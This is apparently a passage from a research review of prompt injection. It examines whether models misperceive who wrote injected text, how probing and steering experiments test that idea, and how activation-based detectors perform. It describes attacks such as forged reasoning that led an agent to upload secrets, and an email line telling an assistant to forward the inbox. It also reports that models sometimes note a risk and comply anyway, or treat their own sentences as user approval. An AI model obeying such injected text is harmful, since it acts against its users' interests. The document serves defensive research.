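If the assistant forwards the inbox, it may have represented the attacker's line as something the user had said, or it may have represented the line correctly as email text and followed it anyway. Testing outputs can't distinguish these two failures, which need different remedies. The second requires training the model to act on its representation of who wrote the text, but that training can't work in the first case because the representation is wrong.

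Ye and colleagues argue that these attacks work because models misperceive the source of the injected text. In their experiments, models already represented injected text as coming from a trusted role before they began to reply, and the strength of that representation predicted whether the attack would work. Changing a passage's style while keeping its argument the same changed both the representation and the attack's success. Telling models in the system prompt to look out for forged reasoning barely helped. On another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate stayed at 96% for gpt-oss-20b and fell from 97% to 92% for gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% for o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still did not identify the forgery.

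On this account, the attacks that models resist are mostly ones they have learned to recognise. That would explain why leading models of late 2025 scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks, while skilled people who could revise their attacks broke the models' defences nearly every time. Relying on recognition also interferes with legitimate use, because a model that protects files by treating every upload request as suspect will treat its user's requests the same way.

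*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models internally register injections but disregard that information. The researchers studied eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). They used probes to predict, from the activations just before each of an agent's turns, whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On tasks, attacks and system prompts left out of training, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. The probes still detected injections when the attack worked. On attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B.

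Some of the accuracy of prompt-injection probes may come from features of the conversation other than the injection. The usual evaluation takes its harmless examples from the same attacked runs, at points before or after the injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that simple statistics of the conversation, mostly position, reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in that evaluation without access to the model's activations. Probes trained in the usual way also flagged most harmless text that resembled an attack.

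*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites figures from Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had received an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model's written reasoning explicitly recognised the risk but the model did nothing to protect against it, which looks like disregard. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not discuss the risk at all.

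Yet a model can recognise a risk without knowing who wrote a sentence. In one of Ye and colleagues' transcripts, the agent read a web page that contained a command to upload secrets and forged reasoning that the upload was permissible. The agent first noted in its own reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, but the forged passage overrode that judgement and the agent uploaded them. It had recognised the danger but not that the permission came from the page. The same may have happened in some of the turns that Dong and colleagues counted.

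*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of counter-evidence. Each prompt contained a command, such as a sum to calculate, and presented it either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. To rule out formatting as a cue, the researchers used quotation marks for only one of these roles in the probe's training data, then reversed this in the test data. The probe still distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.92 in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation reached 0.51.

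These models clearly distinguished a command they were meant to carry out from the same command given as material to process. But the command and the words introducing it were in the same user message, so the experiment did not vary the source. The probe also read the last token before the reply, where a model represents the task it is about to do. It might have detected "calculate" or "summarise" there even if the model had not marked the command itself.

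The three kinds of probe measure different things:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Where it reads | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The role tag around a token | The token itself | Whether the real tag is readable in another direction |
| Dong and colleagues | Whether the latest tool result contains an injection | Just before the agent's turn | Whether the model knows which words are the attacker's |
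| Yu and colleagues | Whether a command is there to be executed or processed | Just before the reply | Whether the model tracks the channel the command came through |

All three results could therefore occur in a single run. The assistant might identify the user's request for a summary and detect something suspicious in the email, but still represent the attacker's line as the user's words.

Gupta and Tembey compared these kinds of signals on the same attacks, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted the role probes to measure the Systemness of injected text. This measure separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, and failed attacks from harmless prompts with 0.63 and 0.76. A probe trained to recognise injections showed the opposite pattern, with higher scores for failed attacks than for successful ones. Both results would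 be expected if recognising an attack usually helps a model refuse it, and if attacks succeed when the injected text gains authority it should not have. This is only weak evidence that failed perception is the more common cause, because every attack was part of a user message, so there was no tool tag for the models to overlook, and the successful attacks may have differed from the failed ones in wording or length.

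The case that models misperceive who wrote the text is strongest for forged reasoning, where the outcome depends on the text's style rather than its argument. When a model follows an openly hostile command that it identified as risky in its own reasoning, it remains plausible that the model knew the command wasn't from the user and followed it anyway. Researchers could test this by measuring the Userness of the injected words in the turns where the model identifies the risk but still complies. A low score would mean that the model had not mistaken the attacker for the user.

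### Larger and newer models

Ye and colleagues measured role scores in models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but they found both correlations between those scores and attack success in gpt-oss-20b only. That model is a favourable case because a linear probe can separate all of its roles unusually well. User and assistant text were clearly separable in every model they tested, but reasoning was less often separable. A linear probe would also miss a marker of who wrote the text if the model stored it in a more complicated form.

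There is behavioural evidence from other models. Forged reasoning succeeded without modification 92% of the time against GLM-4.6, 84% against Kimi-K2 and 74% against MiniMax-M2. Even without an attack, Claude sometimes writes a sentence in its own reply that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. If an agent needs the user's permission for risky steps, the model could in effect approve its own actions this way.

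By June 2026, the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues believe these models reject passages that don't sound like their own reasoning, which still means judging by style. They consider this a safety problem in itself, because a model that has learned to discount its own reasoning may no longer act on it, which would mislead people who read that reasoning to check the model.

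Readers of their work pointed to experiments in which larger models sometimes detect that someone has altered their earlier messages, which is a fair objection to the idea that models cannot tell their own words from other people's. The research team replied that models seem to detect the change when the inserted text is unusual or inconsistent, so they may again be relying on style. The team added that a forgery can influence the answer even after the model has detected it.

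Neither side has role scores for models of that size. Gupta and Tembey's follow-up tested models with at most 35 billion parameters, and Dong and colleagues' probes for Kimi-K3 detect attacks, not roles. But Kimi-K3's weights are public, so researchers could wrap the same web passages in its role tags and repeat the tests on a model more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss-120b.

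## Whether the internal signals control behaviour or only accompany it

Role scores predict whether gpt-oss-20b will carry out an injected command, but what they measure may not cause the behaviour. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer who repeated the role-confusion experiments, compares the role probe to a thermometer, which shows who has a fever, though cooling the thermometer would not cure anyone. If the email assistant forwards the inbox because it represents the attacker's line as the user's words, correcting that representation should stop the forwarding, but the correction will have no effect if the representation only accompanies the real cause.

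### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose writing a command in the style of a user message raises its Userness and, through a separate mechanism, makes the model more obedient. Userness would then predict obedience, but changing Userness directly would not affect obedience.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model may use the information, yet an experimenter who steers along the probe's direction may see no effect. Take an invented residual stream with two numbers,

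$$h_1 = s + 10n, \qquad h_2 = n,$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the model is about to obey the system and $-1$ if it is about to obey the user, and $n$ is irrelevant variation, for example in topic. Later layers read only $h_1$. A probe can recover $s$ exactly by calculating $h_1 - 10h_2$, which cancels the variation. But a steering vector of length 1 in the probe's direction changes $h_2$ by almost 1 and $h_1$ by only 0.1, so it hardly affects the later layers. A vector of the same length along $h_1$ has ten times the effect, although $h_1$ alone is a poor guide to $s$.

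### A replication that could not settle the question

Mogford tested gpt-oss-20b and found effects in the same direction as the original ones, though their sizes differed. Mogford then paired each of 16 harmful questions with two versions of forged reasoning, one that imitated the model's reasoning style and one in plain prose. Steering the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction, without changing the text, shifted CoTness as intended but had little effect on attack success. When steering had brought both versions to a CoTness of about 93%, the stylised forgeries still succeeded 75% of the time and the plain ones 25%.

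Mogford withdrew the claim that CoTness only accompanies the cause after testing whether the same set-up could change behaviour when it should. This positive control used a vector built from the difference between successful and refused attacks. Pushing the plain forgeries towards success with this vector lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, the opposite of the intended effect. Pushing the stylised ones towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75% to 62%. Since even a vector designed to change the decision barely did so, the earlier flat result could not show whether CoTness affects behaviour.

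Patching had a stronger effect. The two versions of each prompt begin with the same text, so Mogford could replace the activations of the stylised forgery with those of the plain one, position by position, in layers 8, 12 and 16. Attack success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. Mogford then replaced only the part of the activations that the role probe reads. Because that part is small, Mogford amplified it and compared it with an equally amplified change in four random dimensions, but found no difference between the two.

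With 16 prompts, a drop from 75% to 25% means 4 successful attacks instead of 12. Each rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the role patch and the random one. Random changes are also much more likely to stop a successful attack than to make a failed one succeed, because a forgery works only if the imitation is good, and almost any disturbance might spoil it. When Yu and colleagues copied activations from hijacked runs of an agent into runs that had resisted the attack, attack success rose to 65.4%, compared with about 6% for random changes.

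Mogford thinks that two other findings support the view that the internal signals only accompany behaviour. About 95% of the difference between the stylised and plain activations lies outside the directions that the role probe reads, and among forgeries of the same style, the probe no longer predicts which ones succeed. The first finding is weak evidence, because rewriting a passage changes much about its representation that has no bearing on obedience, and a small component can be the one that matters. The second is stronger evidence, unless the probe's CoTness score varies too little within one style to predict anything.

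### Wording as an instrument

Charles Ye, the role-confusion paper's lead author, replied under the name charlescye and accepted much of this. Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure the effects of an internal role feature and are not the vector that drives behaviour. The team's early attempts at steering had looked promising but did not prove robust. But Ye wrote that the paper claims role confusion causes prompt injection, not that the probe's direction does. In support, Ye appealed to instrumental variables, a method economists use when they cannot control a cause directly.

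For example, a clinic cannot force people to get a flu vaccine, but it can send reminder letters to a random half of its patients. Suppose the letters raise vaccination from 20% to 40% and lower hospital visits from 10% to 8%. If a letter can affect health only by getting someone vaccinated, the extra vaccinations must have prevented the visits, one for every ten vaccinations. In the injection experiment, the framing of the upload command corresponds to the letter, the perceived role to the vaccine, and obedience to health. The researchers kept the command the same and chose the framing at random, so differences between commands cannot explain the correlation between perceived role and obedience.

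Ye then argued by elimination. Obedience cannot cause Userness, because the probe measures Userness before the model replies. Any third factor that caused both would have to vary with the real role tags, respond to a false declaration that the text comes from the user, and influence obedience. Ye concluded that such a factor could only be the perceived role or a component of it.

This argument omits a possible common cause, the framing itself. A framing might raise Userness and obedience through separate mechanisms, and the one that raises obedience need not affect the probe at all. In the flu example, the letter might also remind people to wash their hands. One of the framings with the lowest Userness in the experiment by Ye and colleagues puts the command inside the record of a tool call, as if it were a search query. The model might ignore the command there because it doesn't look like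 a request, regardless of whom the model identifies as the author. At the other extreme, an imitation chat header separates the command from the web page and suggests that a new message has begun.

The paper's own regression partly tests the assumption that framing works only through the perceived role. If that were true, and Userness measured the perceived role perfectly, the claimed role would add nothing to the prediction once Userness was known. But at equal Userness, the odds of success are about 4.4 times as high for a framing that claims to be the user as for one that claims to be tool output ($e^{0.84+0.64}$), which would turn a 20% chance into 52%. The result gives no support to the assumption, which Ye's argument needs, but it doesn't refute Ye either. Both coefficients are only just statistically significant, and an imperfect probe would leave a similar difference even if framing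 worked only through the perceived role.

Some evidence supports Ye. Among framings that all present the command as the user's, higher Userness still predicted higher success, although formatting differences could again make a command stand out more. Ye concedes that another cause is harder to rule out for forged reasoning. Ye also suspects that CoTness varied too little within each style, which would explain why Mogford's probe stopped predicting success.

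### Steering towards the user

In July 2026, participants in CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge-Boston Alignment Initiative, tried steering on the upload command. By then, five people had told the role-confusion team that their steering had failed, but all five had tried it on forged reasoning.

The CAMBRIA group prepared two versions of a Wikipedia article with a command to upload a file in the middle. Plain text imitating another model's chat format labelled the command as coming from the user in one version and as tool output in the other. They averaged gpt-oss-20b's activations over the command's tokens at layer 11 and subtracted the tool version from the user version. When they added multiples of this vector to the tool version, Userness, measured by a role probe at layer 14, rose to nearly 100%, and the share of runs in which the agent uploaded the file rose from almost 0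 to nearly 80%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced attack success to almost zero. They made 50 attempts at each strength, with 20 for a random vector as a control.

This is much better causal evidence than the correlations, because the text stayed the same while the activations changed. It also avoids the main weakness of Mogford's patching test, since the vector made failed attacks succeed. But the vector contains every difference between the two versions of the command, of which role may be only one. After a user declaration, the command probably also looks more like a live request and less like a quotation, and the model is already closer to obeying it. The vector might therefore encode "carry this out" as well as, or even instead of, "the user wrote this". The group also derived the vector from the command they tested it on, so it is unclear whether it would work on others.

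*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), which compares deference to a cited source with agreement with the user, has a way to purify such a vector. Applied here, one would measure the average shift $a$ from a neutral framing to a user framing, and the shift $b$ from a neutral framing to a tool framing. The part that the two have in common is $m = \tfrac12(a+b)$, and removing it from their difference leaves

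$$v = (a-b) - \frac{(a-b)\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m.$$

This removes the effects that any declaration would have, such as making the command stand out from the page. It cannot remove the effect of the model's readiness to obey, because that readiness probably differs between the framings. Text with no command in it would be a better starting point, such as the web passages that Ye and colleagues used to train their role probes.

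*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a study of steering as a defence, suggests that the role of a text and a model's readiness to obey it can vary independently. Russinovich looked for a direction that makes a model treat text as an instruction to follow. He compared runs in which the model followed an injected instruction with runs in which it resisted one, and corrected for differences in topic and requested action. A direction passed only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injections and adding it made the model follow more. Directions passed both tests in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. Two other directions separated attacks cleanly but failed to steer the model.

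Steering along the direction that separates user text from tool text affected obedience to injected instructions in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. Yet Qwen3-30B is among the models in which Ye and colleagues found that a text's style outweighs its tag. Either Qwen3-30B obeys injections for some reason other than a mistaken role, or the probe found a different direction from the one that later layers use, as in the invented example. In both cases, the steering result in gpt-oss-20b does not show that role confusion explains why other models obey injections.

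Russinovich also studied attacks that keep the user's chosen action and alter only a detail, such as the address to which the assistant sends a reply. Probes could predict whether such an attack would work, but only once the model was generating that detail. Steering did not remove the model's decision to follow the attack, either while the model processed the prompt or while it generated the tool call.

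### When the system and the user disagree

Conflicts between a system message and a user message allow a different test of control, because the model usually has to choose which one to follow. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions whose results a program can check, such as answering in JSON (a format for structured data) or in plain English. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them. As a control, they put both in the user message to measure how much the system message itself matters.

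All eight models could follow the instructions when there was no conflict, but in a conflict they followed the system message from 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when it came first in a user message. Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message least often in conflicts, followed an instruction 29 points less often when it was in the system message than when it came first in a user message.

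In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted, with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes), which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. Some instructions win far more often than others, so a better baseline than chance (50%) is a classifier given only which instructions conflicted, how each was phrased and which one came from the system prompt. That classifier reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes reached 95% and 93%.

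Some signal of this kind has to exist, since a model about to write JSON must differ internally from one about to write prose. But the evidence is against a general signal that the model will follow the system instruction, whatever the conflict is about. Probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 50% on the others in Qwen2.5-7B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b.

For the steering experiment, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and four pairs of conflicting instructions: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe on each conflict at layer 12 and averaged the four resulting directions. Adding this average raised how often the model followed the system instruction from 13.2% to 53.0%. At a lower strength, the average gave 39.5%, compared with 11% to 26% for the individual directions.

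The direction that best separated the outcomes steered poorly, reaching only 15.6%. It came from the formula $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations before the system wins and before the user wins, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group. Like the probe in the invented example, this formula uses some dimensions only to cancel irrelevant variation. That helps a classifier, but it puts much of a steering vector along dimensions that may not affect the decision.

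These percentages cover only coherent replies. One setting seemed to produce 27.6% obedience, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops. Coherent replies can also be wrongly counted as obedient. The check for present tense mostly looked for past-tense verbs, so it accepted a future-tense reply telling someone on a tight budget that they would find no way to save money.

The swapped conflicts test whether the vector makes the model follow the system instruction or just produce one kind of answer. For lists and greetings, the steered model followed the system instruction more than 65% of the time in both versions. For JSON, it did so 85% of the time when the system instruction was to write plain English, but almost never when it was to write JSON. Tense showed the same imbalance, with 95% in one version and almost zero in the other. In two of the four conflicts, then, the vector may have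 made one kind of answer more likely regardless of where the instruction came from.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had already tried to strengthen the authority of system instructions in the same model. Zeng first measured how much each instruction directly raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token. When system and user instructions conflicted, they had opposite effects in about 26% of cases, and the system's instruction had the larger effect in only 11% of those. Social cues had much more influence. When the prompt attributed one instruction to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority, the two had opposite effects in 16% of cases, and the majority's instruction had the larger effect in 72% of those.

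Zeng hoped to transfer that deference to system–user conflicts with a steering vector, calculated as the average activation in majority–minority conflicts minus the average in system–user conflicts. In one test, the system instruction was to use the word "like" at least ten times in an explanation of linear regression, and the user instruction was to use it fewer than twice. The reply contained the word 4 times with weak steering and 20 times with strong steering, so only strong steering met the system instruction. But when Zeng swapped the instructions, strong steering produced 339 uses, which violated the system instruction.

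Zeng concludes that the vector increases obedience to instructions, whoever gives them. The examples fit a simpler explanation at least as well. The 339 uses came from a loop in which the model kept repeating that it was "like a genius", and random vectors also changed the length of replies. The vector also came from comparing two types of conflict, not the system's side with the user's, so there was little reason to expect it to favour the system.

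*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, from the ICLR 2026 conference listings, studies injections that replace the original instruction. Across models, attack templates and several benchmarks, probes could distinguish whether the model was carrying out the original task or the injected one. Steering along a single direction made models carry out the original task more often, with little loss in their general ability to follow instructions.

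That direction controls which task the model does, but it may not represent who asked for the task. In a typical injection test, the only authorised instruction is also the first, so a direction that favours the first task would pass the test too. Researchers could distinguish the two by having the user ask for a different task halfway through a conversation. A direction that favours the first task would make the model resist the new request, which a direction that tracks authority should leave it free to follow.

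### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would change only the model's representation of who wrote a piece of text, and then show that obedience changes as a result. Yu and colleagues have the right kind of controls. They took pairs of user requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and had Qwen-2.5-7B choose a tool. With $d$ as the direction that separates commands to carry out from commands to summarise, they replaced the activation $h$ of one request with

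$$h' = h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h^D - h)\big),$$

where $h^D$ is the activation of the other request. This exchanges a single coordinate. At layers 18 to 22 it flipped between 82% and 98% of tool choices, while exchanging everything except that coordinate flipped 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16 it flipped none.

But both requests were legitimate instructions from the user. If $d$ encoded only the role of a command, the two requests would have had nearly the same coordinate along it, and swapping their coordinates would have changed very little. So $d$ must also encode which task to do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along this direction and does not isolate role.

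To isolate role, researchers could take the web passages from the role probes' training data and subtract their average activations under tool tags from those under user tags. They should test the resulting vector on texts and commands that they did not use to compute it. *Represented but misread* (2026) steered along directions for the authorship and truth of texts, and similarly estimated the direction for each text from other groups of sources. As a positive control, it used the direction along which the model's own answers vary. If steering along a control direction like that changed the model's behaviour but steering along the role direction did not, that would be some evidence that the role direction does not control behaviour.

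The experiment also needs outcomes that distinguish a mistaken role from a general readiness to obey. Suppose the researchers add the user-minus-tool vector to part of an email. The two explanations predict different results in most of these cases:

| Steered text and test | If the vector carries role | If the vector carries readiness to obey |
|---|---|---|
| The email says to forward the inbox | The assistant forwards it | The assistant forwards it |
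| The email says "my flight leaves on Tuesday", and the user asks when their own flight leaves | The assistant answers "Tuesday" | The assistant says it does not know |
| The user asks who wrote the line about the inbox | The assistant answers that the user did | The assistant names the email's sender |

The steering experiments on injected commands described here cover only the first row. The row about the flight is useful because it involves no command.

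The steering should be no stronger than the difference that real tags produce, since a larger change might push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Random vectors of the same size should have little effect. Removing the role component from a successful attack should also make the attack fail, which would show that the attack depends on it. With 400 attempts per condition, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect differences that Mogford's 16 prompts could not. Gupta and Tembey also call for successful and failed attacks matched in wording and length.

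ASIDE, which gives data tokens different embeddings, would allow an even cleaner test, because researchers could swap those embeddings at the input. Ordinary models don't mark data tokens this way, so any result from them will depend on how well the vector isolates role. The test should include Qwen3-30B. If a cleaner role vector changed obedience there too, the earlier failure was probably due to the probe's direction. If it changed the answer about the flight but not the response to the injected command, that would mean Qwen3-30B can mistake who is speaking, but doesn't obey the command because of that mistake.

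## Detecting injected instructions from a model's internal activity

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows whether the signal it detects causes the model to follow injected commands. If these commands reliably change the email assistant's activations, the email program can check the activations before the assistant replies, and hold back a suspicious email or ask the user about it. It is difficult to catch attacks without also stopping many harmless emails.

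### Attention that shifts to the injected text

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that during an attack, certain attention heads at the last token of the prompt shift attention from the original instruction to the injected one. The paper calls this the distraction effect. The original instruction received less attention under types of attack that succeeded more often.

Their detector needs to know which tokens belong to the instruction and which to the data. For each head $h$, it adds up the attention weights from the last token to the instruction:

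$$A_h = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{instruction}} a_{h,i}$$

To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues took 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4 and made a second copy of each that ended with a command to ignore the previous instruction. A head qualified if

$$(\mu_{\text{clean}} - 4\sigma_{\text{clean}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $A_h$ in each group. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed, or roughly three out of 1,024. The average of $A_h$ over these heads is the focus score, and the detector flags a prompt when the score falls below a threshold. On two benchmarks of mostly short prompts, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 in five models. Averaging over all heads of Llama 3 8B instead gave only 0.82 on one of these benchmarks.

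Flagging every injection has a cost, because the assistant would have ignored some of them anyway. If the email program blocks such an email, the user loses the summary for nothing. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore predict separately whether a prompt contains an injection and whether the injection will succeed. For every head, they calculate the instruction's share of the attention that goes to either the instruction or the data:

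$$\rho_h = \frac{A_h^{\text{instruction}}}{A_h^{\text{instruction}} + A_h^{\text{data}}}$$

Two linear probes use these ratios. The existence probe is trained on clean and attacked prompts, while the breach probe is trained only on attacked prompts, which the team labelled by running the model and checking whether it followed the injected instructions. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

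In one test, Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts using a simple prompt, and 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. Detectors that looked only for the presence of an injection rejected 89% to 100% of those 322 prompts. BASIS rejected 12.4% of them and missed 8 of the 178 attacks that succeeded. Across four tasks and six models, BASIS rejected 18.4% of the failed attacks and caught 93.2% of the successful ones.

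The existence probe used only about 10 heads per task in Qwen3-8B, while the breach probe typically used 100 to 300, and the two sets were largely different. The existence score also predicted attack success less well than the breach probe, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.95. Both results support the earlier distinction between registering an injection and obeying it. But they don't show that the breach heads cause the model to obey, because the probe may detect an outcome that other components have already determined.

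### Activations before and after the data

An injection adds a task that the user did not set. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, look for that change with a detector called TaskTracker. It runs the model once on the user's task alone and once on the task followed by the data. Both times, a template asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and TaskTracker saves the activations at the last token before the model writes anything. It then takes the difference,

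$$\Delta = h(\text{task} + \text{data}) - h(\text{task}),$$

and a linear probe converts $\Delta$ into a score. Subtracting the activations for the user's own task lets one probe work for many different tasks. The researchers also trained a small network that expresses the change as a distance, which should be short for clean data and long for data with an injection.

The training data consisted of encyclopedia paragraphs, some with an added trivia question or everyday language task. It contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, which, along with coding tasks, made up most of the test data. The linear probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer in each of six models. The distance was about the same whether or not the model obeyed the injection. Like the existence probe in BASIS, TaskTracker detects whether an injection is present but does not predict whether it will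 succeed.

### Activations at a single point

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, put only the external text into a user message, without the user's task. They train a linear classifier on the residual stream at the last token to predict whether the text contains an injected instruction, and flag the text if the predicted probability is above 50%. The training set had 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and the team chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on held-out examples. They reason that an injection is itself an instruction, and that instruction-tuned models represent text containing instructions differently from other text.

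AEGIS, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, rests on the same idea but uses only 200 clean and 200 attacked examples. For each of several layers it calculates a direction

$$w = \Sigma_I^{-1}(\mu_I - \mu_K),$$

where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_K$ are the average activations for instructions and for ordinary text, and $\Sigma_I$ describes how the activations for instructions vary. The inverse reduces the weight of dimensions in which instructions differ among themselves, for instance between "summarise" and "TL;DR". AEGIS projects the activations onto $w$ at each layer, adds up the standardised results, and flags the text if the sum exceeds a threshold set on harmless text.

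### The same detectors on the same benchmark

Two of these teams tested detectors on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of seven language tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. A false alarm is a clean text that the detector flags.

| Detector | Measured by | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Zou and colleagues | 0% | 53% |
| TaskTracker | Zou and colleagues | 5% | 9% |
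| PIShield | Zou and colleagues | 1% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Chen, Yin and colleagues | 38.6% | 0% |
| PIShield, retrained on 200 examples | Chen, Yin and colleagues | 81.7% | 0.4–3.2% |
| AEGIS | Chen, Yin and colleagues | 2.9% | 0–0.2% |

(The text of the AEGIS paper gives its false-alarm rate as 0.29%, but the reported accuracies fit only the 2.9% in the results table.)

Attention Tracker missed half of the attacks in one test and flagged over a third of the clean texts in the other, although Hung and colleagues, who invented it, had measured an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on this benchmark. AUROC only measures how well a detector ranks attacked prompts against clean ones, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. Hung and colleagues also averaged the AUROC over separate combinations of tasks, so focus scores could separate attacks from clean prompts within each combination even if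 no single threshold worked for all of them.

PIShield's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 81.7% when another team rebuilt it. The team trained it on 200 examples instead of 20,000, to match the small amount of data that AEGIS uses, and always read the middle layer instead of choosing the best one. The team reports that PIShield came close to AEGIS when trained on the full data, so the poor result does not mean that the signal is missing. A more likely explanation is that activations have thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can separate 200 examples perfectly in many ways, most of which fail on new text. The team says it tuned thresholds to give about 1% false alarms on a separate set of harmless texts, but PIShield's threshold did not carry over to the benchmark.

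Long documents also caused many false alarms. On two sets of questions about long texts, Zou and colleagues found that Attention Tracker flagged 99% and 98% of the clean documents and TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71%, while PIShield flagged 2% and 0%. PIShield had the advantage of training on texts of up to 10,000 words, while TaskTracker was trained mostly on single paragraphs. The researchers also split documents that were too long for a detector and counted the whole document as attacked if any piece was flagged, which gives a long document more chances to cause a false alarm.

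### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most emails are not attacks. Suppose that an email program checks 100,000 emails a day, that 20 of them contain an injection, and that the detector catches 95% of injections. (All of these figures are invented.) It then raises 19 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of emails with an injection, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged email really contains an attack is

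$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0002 \times 0.95}{0.0002 \times 0.95 + 0.9998 \times 0.01} \approx 1.9\%.$$

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one clean email in 5,000. The tests above used at most a few thousand clean texts, too few to measure a rate that low with much confidence.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many texts for a single task. If an agent reads 50 web pages and files, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 39%. A detector with this error rate can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a slower, more careful check, but it would be a nuisance if every alarm blocked the email.

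### What the detectors respond to

A detector might raise an alarm because a text contains an instruction, because it contains an instruction the user has not authorised, or because it resembles attacks in the training data. Only an unauthorised instruction is a prompt injection. An ordinary email may also contain an instruction, such as a request to bring the slides to a meeting.

PIShield cannot tell whether the user authorised an instruction, because it never receives the user's task. It gives an email the same score whether the user asked for a summary or told the assistant to follow the email's instructions. TaskTracker and BASIS do receive the task, but their training labels mark any instruction inserted into the data as an attack, so they have no examples of authorised ones to learn from. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a detector designed to consider whether an instruction aligns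 with the intended task. After training on eight domains of the paper's own benchmark, the detector also performed well on IHEval, a separate benchmark that covers rule-following and tool use.

TaskTracker responds to more than the presence of a question. In one test, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared paragraphs that directly asked the reader to name the capital of France with paragraphs that mentioned the same question in passing and answered it. A probe on a late layer of Phi-3 3.8B told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.997, but a probe on an early layer reached only 0.58.

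Chat logs were harder for TaskTracker because they are full of requests that the model should not carry out when its task is to summarise the log. With a prompt that merely introduced the text as a conversation, harmless logs had an average distance of 1.15 in Mixtral 8x7B, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for text with an injection. When the prompt strongly emphasised that the model should ignore instructions in the log, the distance fell to 0.54. Since the logs were the same, the distance must partly reflect how the model interprets them. This suggests that TaskTracker measures something close to whether the model treats the text as giving it a task, which depends on context but not on whether the model will carry out the task.

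Probes can also pick up cues that have little to do with instructions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tested probes in six open models on conversations that matched attacked ones except that they lacked the injection. Probes with standard training flagged 41% to 80% of these, and 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. Adding both kinds of example to the training data, labeled as clean, cut these rates to 4–27% and 3–16%, respectively. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before. Much of the false-alarm problem therefore came from the choice of training examples. The same examples also improved a filter that reads only the text, so the probes' improvement is not evidence that activations are especially useful.

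### Unfamiliar attacks and longer tasks

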